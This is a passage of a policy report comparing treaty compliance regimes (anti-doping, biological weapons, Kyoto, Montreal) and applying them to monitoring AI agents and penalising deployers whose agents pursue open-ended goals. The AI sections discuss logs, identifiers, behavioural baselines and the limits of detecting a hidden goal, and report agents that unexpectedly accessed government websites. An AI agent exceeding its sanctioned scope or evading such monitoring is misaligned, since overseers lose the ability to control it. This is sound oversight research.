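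Russia says little now stands in the way of reinstatement. In August the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, expected a settlement in court, a visit from WADA's auditors and reinstatement by autumn, according to Vesti. But in September RUSADA's director general, Veronika Loginova, said WADA's experts would not come to Russia for safety reasons, Lenta.ru reported. Talks about the audit continued, and Russia maintained that it had fixed the earlier problems.

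WADA decided in 2023 that it would need to visit in person. The requirement is sensible after the altered data, but it means Russia cannot prove its compliance while WADA considers a visit unsafe. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said on 26 November that trust in RUSADA remained very limited (Ushakova 2026, in the newspaper *Izvestia*).

Russia also owes WADA money. In 2023 WADA said that Russia did not intend to pay because it no longer recognised the way European countries divide their contributions. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) reports that Russia now says it sent about $1.27 million in December 2024, but that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the transfer under international sanctions.

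### The enforcer's paymasters and hosts

The United States owes WADA far more than Russia does. It has withheld its dues partly over 23 Chinese swimmers whose positive tests WADA blamed on contaminated food. Thirteen of them competed at the Tokyo Olympics and won several medals, including three golds, according to Front Office Sports.

American critics suspected that WADA had gone easy on a powerful country. A Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case found no favouritism and considered WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable, but criticised how Chinese officials had handled the positive tests. The review did not satisfy the critics, because WADA had chosen the reviewer. The Biden administration withheld US funding from WADA in 2024, and the Trump administration did the same in 2025 and 2026.

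WADA could lose twice the amount of the unpaid bill because the Olympic movement matches governments' contributions. The American share for 2026 was $3.96 million. If WADA also lost the matching money, it would be short by $7.9 million, about 15% of its budget for the year. WADA has already cut research funding and left posts unfilled.

The United States lost its seat on WADA's executive committee in January 2025 because it had not paid its dues. Carveth reports that a spending law signed in February 2026 set aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors have examined the agency. WADA rejected the demand for an audit. USADA supports withholding payment to force reform, but doing so also makes the United States a free-rider on the system it criticises. If any large contributor could set its own conditions, WADA would become wary of offending the countries that fund it.

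WADA has considered a rule that could bar officials from major events, even on their own soil, if their country withholds its dues, according to Fortune (2026). WADA strongly denied trying to keep President Trump away from the World Cup or the Los Angeles Olympics, according to Reuters' *WADA refutes report it is mulling rule that could bar US officials* (2026). Days later, WADA's executive committee postponed a decision on the rule until September, after the World Cup. The ban would be hard to enforce in Los Angeles, where American authorities control security and the border. Even the 2020 award let host governments invite Russian officials whom it otherwise barred.

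The IOC had more leverage when American cities wanted to host the Games. In July 2024 it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City with a clause that lets it withdraw them if the United States does not respect WADA's "supreme authority". *Is Salt Lake City on Thin Ice* notes that no earlier host contract had a termination clause specifically about WADA. According to ABC News' *Could a doping probe strip Salt Lake City of the 2034 Olympics?*, the IOC also got Utah politicians to promise to push for an end to an FBI investigation of the Chinese case.

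The FBI could investigate because of the Rodchenkov Act, an American law that covers doping conspiracies abroad and is named after the Moscow laboratory's former director. ABC News' *IOC awards 2034 Winter Games to Utah* reports that the IOC and WADA had lobbied against it. They had some reason to fear that every powerful country would start policing its rivals' athletes. But national investigators can also expose failures that WADA has an interest in hiding, and an Olympic contract is a poor place to decide whether they should investigate.

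Hosting the Sochi Games also gave Russia the opportunity to cheat, because its own officials ran the anti-doping laboratory. From January 2027, a host country's anti-doping agency may no longer plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympics and Paralympics. WADA adopted this rule despite American opposition, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). The Los Angeles Games will be the first Summer Olympics under the rule.

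## Which conditions separate success from failure

Russia could hide its athletes' positive tests because it controlled the laboratory, which suggests that restraint needs an enforcer independent of the violator. Yet the Montreal Protocol, the most successful of the four regimes, leaves enforcement to its own members. Its advantages were affordable substitutes, few producers, emissions that scientists could measure, and trade bans that members had their own reasons to impose. Two treaties that lacked some of these conditions help show how much they matter. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Kyoto Protocol relied on penalties that countries had to impose on themselves.

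### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. It has a similar aim to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a plan to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses that were more useful for war than natural strains. In 1973 the government founded an agency called Biopreparat to carry out much of the work. At its peak the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*.

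Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked in it. The first senior defector left in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to calling the programme purely defensive.

Inspections would have made the large Soviet biological weapons programme riskier to run, but might not have exposed it. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, so inspectors would have found plenty of lawful research. Syria hid part of its chemical arsenal from inspectors for years. It is also unclear what penalty would have deterred the Soviet leaders. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even a 900-page history could not settle why they wanted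 the weapons or whom they meant to use them against.

The United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 2001. The convention's members are now discussing compliance and verification again. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after their August 2026 session, members had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a conference in 2027.

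### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 by about 5% on average, mostly relative to 1990 levels. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty.

Barrett points out that the country first had to agree to its next limit. If it expected to emit 900 tonnes in the next period, it could refuse to join unless its limit was 1,030 tonnes. The 130-tonne penalty would then lower the limit to the 900 tonnes it planned to emit anyway. The country could also miss the second target and carry the debt forward again. The penalty was also not legally binding, because that would have required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

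The other parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but doing so would also have hurt some of them. Excluding a large seller would have raised the permit price for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would have lowered it for sellers.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it. It withdrew in 2012 and never faced the penalty for missing its target. The countries that stayed in met their limits, but some did so by buying permits, and others had limits that required no cuts. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and after the Soviet collapse its emissions in 2005 were 29% below that.

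### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Cheap substitutes | Few producers | Observable violations | Penalties that do not hurt the punisher | Independent enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly: they added little to the price of finished goods | Yes: a few companies dominated | Mostly: the gases reach the air, but tracing them took years | Yes: trade bans protected members' own industries | Partly: members judge one another, but scientists measure independently | Near-complete phase-out |
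| Anti-doping | No: legal training gives less of an advantage | No: many athletes can dope | Poorly: most dopers seem to pass their tests | Mostly: rivals gain from a ban | Partly: outside agencies test, but Russia ran its own laboratory | Doping common at two events in 2011 |
| Fishing controls | No: cheating brings in extra fish | No: many thousands of boats, though fewer ports | Partly: cameras suit large boats better than small ones | Partly: ports lose business, but lawful fishers gain | Partly: port states can act when flag states do not | Mixed |
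| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly: well-equipped armies have other weapons | No: thousands of plants handle relevant chemicals | Partly: attacks leave traces, but hidden stocks may not | Rarely: cheap penalties are weak, and strong ones are costly | Partly: the OPCW investigates, but states decide on penalties | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria kept using gas |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unclear: the United States gave up its weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted more | No: civilian laboratories can do the work | No: there are no inspections | No: the treaty sets no penalties | No: complaints go to the Security Council, where Moscow has a veto | Large-scale Soviet violation |
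| Kyoto Protocol | No: replacing fossil fuels was expensive | No: nearly all production causes emissions | Yes: national figures showed who was over the limit | No: a trading ban would hurt other members | No: violators had to agree to their own next limit | The United States stayed out and Canada left |

A treaty can fail even when violations are visible. Canada published figures showing it was missing its Kyoto target and faced no consequences. Independent enforcers can also fail. Anti-doping agencies can ban athletes without their governments' consent, but they miss most of those who dope. Independence matters most where the violator would otherwise supply the evidence, as the Moscow anti-doping laboratory did. The Montreal Protocol needed it less because anyone with the right instruments can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air.

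The Montreal Protocol differs most clearly from the other treaties in that there were few producers and members had their own interest in its penalties. These conditions were connected, because the few companies that could make substitutes wanted the trade bans enforced. Cheap substitutes also reduced a country's gain from cheating, so a moderate penalty could deter it.

A dispute over steel tariffs supports the point about penalties. The United States imposed the tariffs in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect. Barrett argues the threat was credible because the European tariffs would have hurt only the target. In fact, European shoppers would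 have paid more for some goods, but European producers would have gained, which made the threat easier to carry out than a suspension of Kyoto permit trading.

When governments punish chemical attacks, they mostly have to choose between strong penalties and ones that put little burden on themselves. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the poisonings of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The sanctions put little burden on Britain, but they are unlikely to outweigh whatever the Russian state hoped to gain from the poisonings.

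A better test of the conditions is a regime that changed its rules while the technology and the industry stayed much the same. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes one, the rules against oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anybody was watching, and discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. After 1978 tankers had to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo.

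The new rule made violations easier to see and penalties harder to avoid at the same time, so this case does not show how much each change improved compliance. But tanker owners who had ignored the old rule for decades obeyed the new one, even though it cost them more.

### Help or punishment?

Scholars of international law disagree about why countries break treaties, and therefore about how to respond. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials have too little time to keep recalculating whether a treaty is worth obeying, so they follow the established rule. They also helped negotiate the treaty, so it probably serves their country's interests reasonably well.

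When a country falls short of its treaty obligations, Chayes and Chayes look first for unclear wording, a lack of capacity or a change that takes longer than expected. Any government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to pass laws, write regulations and get power companies and drivers to obey them. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour funding, technical help, open reporting and a way to settle disputes. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

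They do not claim to have measured how often states comply, and they doubt that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to convert that record into a compliance rate. They treat states' general tendency to comply as a useful working assumption.

Downs and colleagues reply that even a high rate of compliance would prove little, because states may avoid signing treaties they would be tempted to break. They imagine a school orchestra that rehearses much less than before and still makes few mistakes. This would not show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music. They define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling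 convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to each of two countries, and a cheater gains an extra 15 before the other side suspends the treaty. If benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of delay, the cheater loses 9.5 + 9.0, or about 18.5, from a two-year suspension, which is enough to deter it. A more ambitious treaty might be worth 20 a year, with a gain of 100 from cheating, and deterrence would then take a six-year suspension. If the treaty were worth 30 a year and the gain from cheating were 600, even a permanent suspension would not be enough, because the cheater would lose only 570.

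Downs and colleagues reach a similar result with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Several episodes fit the management view of Chayes and Chayes. The OPCW responded to late declarations with advice, and developing countries phased out CFCs with the help of extra time and money. The return of CFC-11 also fits, because China apparently stopped the private companies responsible without facing international sanctions.

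The enforcement view explains the deliberate violations better. Neither vague wording nor a lack of money explains the Soviet biological weapons programme, Syria's gas attacks or the sample swaps in Sochi. New England skippers stood to earn far more from illegal fishing than they risked in penalties. Downs and colleagues add that international fisheries commissions had serious trouble with compliance even though many of the main violators were countries rich enough to monitor their fleets. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than they had announced.

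Both sides can cite the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues call it shallow, partly because of a disputed finding that countries would have cut their emissions voluntarily. That description fits the original 50% cut better than the complete phase-out that followed. When the treaty became more demanding, the parties extended the export bans, as the enforcement view predicts, but they also created a fund to help poorer members. The two approaches can also work through the same instrument. For example, the fund got Mauritania to report its data by threatening to withhold money.

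Help seems to work when a government wants to comply but cannot, while punishment is necessary when the violator profits from everyone else's restraint. The two cases are hard to tell apart because a government that intends to cheat can plead incapacity. But free-riding is by definition the second case, so Downs and colleagues' argument for punishment carries more weight for restraint norms.

### Why six cases prove little

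If each of the five conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and six regimes can cover at most six of them. The Montreal Protocol had several favourable conditions, so its success cannot show which of them were necessary. Comparing it with Kyoto does not identify them either, because the two treaties differ in almost every column of the table as well as in the size of the task.

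The sample is also biased toward famous cases. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and they know about the Soviet violation because insiders talked. Such a table is less likely to include agreements that succeeded quietly, and it cannot count undiscovered violations. Failed negotiations are also missing because they left no treaty to examine.

The verdicts were also reached in hindsight, and Barrett remarks that protecting the ozone layer appears easy only in retrospect. CFC substitutes look cheap now, but key ones were not ready when governments signed the treaty.

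These regimes are unusual among arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, listed in an Uppsala University database, by how compliance is overseen. Some allow an independent body to verify compliance. Others require states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

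The four main regimes, with their inspectors, laboratories and reporting rules, are therefore more closely monitored than many arms control agreements. The count covers only the terms of agreements, so it cannot show that oversight improves compliance. Some agreements may have no oversight because they require little, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, since it required the Soviet Union to give up a great deal.

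Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the same database to score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, while START I, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to politics. The two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand checks from each other, whereas treaties among many countries had weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. Both studies came out of a two-day research event, and the scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so small differences between treaties mean little.

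START I also seems to count against the enforcement view. According to Downs and colleagues, it cut delivery vehicles such as missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%, although it had no provision for punishing violations. They suggest that the cuts may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed because the Soviet system was collapsing. Another explanation is that each side could punish the other by rebuilding its own arsenal without anyone else's agreement.

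## Detecting AI agents that break a restraint norm

A limited-ambition AI agent and an open-ended one can run the same model on the same chips and differ only in their instructions, so finding an agent running in a data centre is not evidence of a violation in the way that finding a steroid in an athlete's urine is. The detection methods of the four regimes have rough counterparts for AI, but most would show how much an agent does rather than what goal it has. Records of an agent's instructions and actions come closest to showing its goal, and the companies that run the agents mostly hold those records.

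### What an observer could see

In the earlier example of two competing sales firms, one runs an agent that must stop at 200 new customers and may spend at most $50,000, while the other tells the same model to maximise profit. Both agents write emails and buy advertising, and both reach 200 customers on day 60, having spent $45,000. Until then, an outsider may see no difference between them. From day 61 the first agent is idle, while the second keeps working and spends $1,000 a day, exceeding $50,000 on day 66.

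Breaches of the norm's three parts therefore leave different evidence. Payment records can show that an agent exceeded the spending cap, but its goal appears only in the instruction. Activity on day 61, after the stopping point, can suggest that the agent failed to stop, but it proves little because the firm may have given the agent a new and equally limited task.

| Precedent | AI counterpart | Who could observe it | Why it may miss a violation |
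|---|---|---|---|
| Gases in the atmosphere | computing use, payments, web traffic | cloud companies, banks, websites | heavy use is lawful and does not reveal a goal |
| Factory declarations | registered data centres, retained logs | inspectors and auditors with access | a register covers chips, and logs may be incomplete |
| Biological passport | a change from the agent's past behaviour | the company that hosts the agent | a new task also changes behaviour |
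| Vessel tracking | agent identifiers | websites, banks, other agents | an identifier does not prove that the stated goal is the real one |

### Computing use, payments and traffic

Cloud companies can measure how much computing power each customer uses, banks see payments, and websites see how often an agent sends requests. They already keep their own records, so they depend less on the deployer's honesty, much as a station in South Korea could measure CFC-11 from China.

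In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose continuous monitoring of this kind as the main layer of a future AI treaty. Their network would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use with information that companies volunteer. Anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The proposal addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection.

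However, these traces mainly measure scale. Signs of new CFC-11 production were enough to show a violation, but heavy spending and computing use may not be, because a firm with ten limited-ambition agents, each with $50,000 to spend, may lawfully use as much of both as a firm with one open-ended agent.

Traces are more useful where the norm sets a numerical limit. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that automated monitoring could flag large transactions, heavy computing use or an agent that starts many other agents. The company hosting the agent could then pause it until the user confirms the action, as a bank does when it suspects fraud. But a bank sees only the payments it processes, so checking a cap on total spending would require several companies to combine their records.

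### What the verification studies cover

Two detailed studies of AI verification deal mostly with chips, training and large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how rival governments could check each other's compliance. They concentrate on locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the model a government tests is the one in use. Their estimates of how long each mechanism would take to develop date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

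| Mechanism | Estimated time | Would it reveal an agent's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | under 1 year | no |
| Chips that report their own location | at least 2 years | no |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | no, since the same model can receive different instructions |
| Keeping a model inside known data centres | 1–5 years | no, but inspectors would know where it runs |
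| Software that checks a model's inputs and outputs | 1–2 years | possibly |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | under 1 year | possibly, if staff know the goal |
| Models trained to follow agreed principles | "1–100?" years | no, but a model might refuse a prohibited goal |

Software that checks a model's inputs and outputs could in principle look for a missing budget or stopping point. Governments would first have to know where every copy of the model was running, then confirm that the software was running alongside each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to keep track of every copy is to keep the model in a few closely monitored data centres.

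Governments could instead agree on principles that models must be trained to follow, such as refusing to help break an international agreement. If that agreement included the restraint norm, a model might decline an instruction to increase profit without limit, and inspectors could check how developers had trained it instead of reading every instruction. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible within a few years for 2024 systems, but that for much more capable systems it may be as hard as aligning AI with human values in general, which explains the very wide range in the table.

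*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Together they should establish that declared computing was used as claimed and that no large-scale computing went undeclared.

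One technique is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Baker and colleagues include users' prompts in the data that rules could cover, so their scheme could in principle check a rule about an agent's instructions. But the scheme is designed for activity that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. That might cover an AI company's whole service, but one sales firm's agent would be far too small. Baker and colleagues think chip features and data interception might eventually extend checks to small uses of the most advanced models. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but think the technical methods still need substantial research.

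Neither study suggests that power readings could identify a goal. Scher and Thiergart think even the type of work a chip is doing would be difficult to infer from its power consumption if a government wanted to hide it. Baker and colleagues think such readings may distinguish training from everyday use, but are too coarse for rules that prohibit only some uses.

Giving inspectors more access can also expose a country's secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. A large run is fairly visible because it needs chips, power and coordination. However, the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military, so inspectors could learn much more than whether the run was declared. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which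 leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand further access. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Partly because of that gap, the treaty they signed left out underground tests.

An agent's instructions may be just as sensitive. A sales firm's prompt, for example, could contain its prices and customer list. The managed access that chemical inspectors accept suggests a compromise, in which an auditor sees only the target, the budget and the stopping date. The auditor would then have less evidence for judging whether the visible goal was the real one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could read the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. They estimate that this would take one to four years to develop.

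### Logs and the people who read them

An agent's activity log can be far more complete than a fishing crew's logbook. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which is harder to arrange for human workers. The company hosting the agent can record its instructions and actions. The websites and tools the agent uses can keep separate records, and an investigator could compare the two, much as the OPCW compares one country's declared exports with another's declared imports.

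An investigator with a complete log could settle the sales example quickly by reading the instruction and checking whether the agent stopped. Chan and colleagues note that logs can link an agent's behaviour to its user's choices. They add that some effects appear only after an agent has finished, and that one agent may continue another's work. Companies may therefore have to keep logs for a long time, and investigators may have to read several agents' logs together.

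*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one hosting platform, Agentverse, that keeps only recent log entries, with no searchable history and no alerts about unexpected behaviour. If somebody downloads a model and runs it independently, there may be no hosting company to keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help oversee such agents when they run on a large scale.

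Confidentiality is another reason to keep records short. In 2024 some cloud companies offered business customers a service without lasting logs, subject to automated checks for abuse. An agent that handles someone's email, money and files also produces a record of that person's life, which a government could misuse. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend giving each reader of the records only the information that reader needs. A regulator might normally see only statistics, and get identifiable records only after showing a compelling need.

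Outside auditors may soon have more access to the leading developers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic promised outside evaluators embedded access to its systems when it called for slower AI development, and that OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for independent external auditors and a committee to review their findings. California has also passed laws to certify evaluators and register auditors. The September pledges concern the development and safety of powerful models, so an auditor could confirm that a company had kept them without looking at the goals its customers set.

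### Changes in an agent's behaviour

The athlete biological passport compares an athlete's test results with their own earlier ones. A hosting company could do the same for an agent by recording how much it usually spends, how many people it contacts and when it stops. If a sales agent had contacted 30 to 50 companies a day for months and then began contacting 400, the hosting company could ask the agent's deployer why.

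Comparison with past records is less informative for agents than for athletes. An athlete's blood values normally stay within a fairly narrow range, but an agent's behaviour can change completely when it gets a new task or a newer model. The busy sales agent may be preparing for a trade fair. An agent that had an open-ended goal from its first day would show no change, just as a passport is less informative about an athlete who was already doping when testing began.

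Hosting companies could reduce false alarms by comparing an agent only with its own earlier runs of the same kind of task. Chan and colleagues mention flagging unusual behaviour as one use of real-time monitoring, but this comparison would still need testing. Until someone measures its error rate, an unusual pattern is better treated as a reason to examine the logs than as proof of a violation.

### Agent identifiers

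Fishing authorities use beacons to identify ships and track their locations. Similarly, an agent identifier would let a website, bank or other agent recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosting companies attach identifiers to an agent's important actions, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. An identifier could be as simple as a line of text sent with each request, or it could use cryptography to prove where the request came from.

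The identifier could also point to an "agent card", which might list the agent's developer, its user, the tools it can access and its goal. For the restraint norm, the card could state the target, the budget and the stopping date. An advertising platform that received an order after that date would then have grounds to report or refuse it.

A card like this is still a declaration by the deployer, as a ship's registration is by its owner. The platform can see that its own order is late, but only someone with access to the logs could check whether the stated goal matches the instruction the agent received. Identifiers would make such checks easier, because a regulator who received a complaint could match it to an agent and ask the hosting company to investigate. But agents without identifiers would be missing from the data, and vessel tracking has the same main gap.

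### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines public information about 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. It covers agents that could pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". Some of the information a regulator would need was available, but much of it was not.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
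| Describes a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Shows users a detailed record of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| Publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Signs the agent's web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Does not document telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Companies may have safeguards they have not made public, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the entries. Practices may have changed during 2026. But at the end of 2025, an outsider could not have confirmed from public documents that most of these agents met even basic monitoring requirements.

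Almost all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few developers might be able to check a large share of them. But responsibility is often divided. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's owner cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. A rule requiring logs would have to specify which company keeps the instruction and which keeps the record of actions.

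### Detection delays and the speed of agents

Scientists first reported the return of CFC-11 about five years after its decline had slowed. Retests have exposed some Olympic dopers eight years after they competed. Delays like these would matter more with agents, because, as Chan and colleagues warn, an agent can take several consequential actions before a person notices. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, an invented but modest rate, the number grows quickly:

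| Time until detection | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| One minute | 6 |
| One day | 8,640 |
| 90 days | about 780,000 |
| Five years | about 15.8 million |

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent does. A firm that overspends on advertising can compensate its rival later. The norm is meant to stop agents from gaining money, computing power or influence, and months of such gains may be harder to undo. Similarly, Daley writes that monitors have "information, not a warning" if they find a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

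Automated monitoring could respond within seconds, but only to problems that software can recognise immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore consider it best suited to clear rules, such as usage caps and limits on an agent's tools. Spending caps and stopping dates are similarly clear. To decide whether an instruction is really open-ended, a person may have to read it in context, which could take days or weeks. A slow review can still deter a deployer that expects to be penalised later.

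Even developers with full access to their own systems have been surprised by what their agents did. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and data from the Census Bureau, but OpenAI said it had found no access to nonpublic SEC information. The disclosure came from what the company's chief executive called an "extensive and ongoing" review of agents' internet use during training and evaluation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The agents were under test rather than pursuing a customer's goal, but the incident suggests that developers need to check their records promptly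 as well as keep them.

Inspection rules can also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They expect inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

### What whistleblowers could add

Insiders exposed the Russian doping programme and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Insiders could be especially useful for enforcing a norm about goals, because an employee may know an agent's real purpose even when its computing use looks ordinary. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations confidentially so they can report false ones. Staff could also meet inspectors regularly in person, report anonymously and receive rewards.

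Insider reporting works best when many people know about the violation. The published lists of contributors to three major AI models range from 287 to 1,254 names. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%, compared with about 5% for five people. Training a major model involves hundreds of staff, but only a few may know what instruction an AI sales agent received. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses. They suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them.

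American law protects AI whistleblowers unevenly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reported an open-ended agent might therefore have no protection while the restraint norm remained voluntary. California's AI safety law protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only if the risk is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed whom the law covers.

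A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Neither had become law by late August. Even these protections might not cover someone who reports that a sales agent has no stopping point, because a single agent could pose little danger. Making the norm a legal requirement would help, since the employee could then report a violation without proving a danger.

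Employees also need someone outside the company to tell. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Speaking publicly can be expensive. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but an employee at a small firm that deploys agents could not count on the same attention.

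## Raising the cost of defection for AI deployers

Catching a deployer running an open-ended agent achieves little unless somebody penalises it. The restraint norm is not law, so the deployer can't be fined for breaking it. The companies that supply deployers could instead cut off those that defect, as ports turn away suspect fishing vessels. Some types of supplier are few enough to make good chokepoints, but these companies compete with one another, and several run agents of their own.

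### Six possible chokepoints

A treaty requires port officials to refuse a ship when they have good evidence that it fished illegally, but AI suppliers have no such duty. A cloud company that refused to host an open-ended agent would probably lose the customer to a competitor.

| Chokepoint | How concentrated | Whom it could refuse | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | very | states and large buyers, but not firms that rent computing power | large orders, some of them to Chinese suppliers |
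| Cloud providers | fairly: Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest | any customer that rents computing power | the customer's whole account |
| Model developers | fairly: three model families support most widely used agents | any deployer without a model of its own | usage fees |
| Online platforms | varies by market | users who send agents to the site | commissions and some advertising |
| Payment firms | fairly: few card networks, but many banks | any deployer that pays by card | transaction fees |
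| Insurers | little | deployers that need cover | premiums, but also claims |

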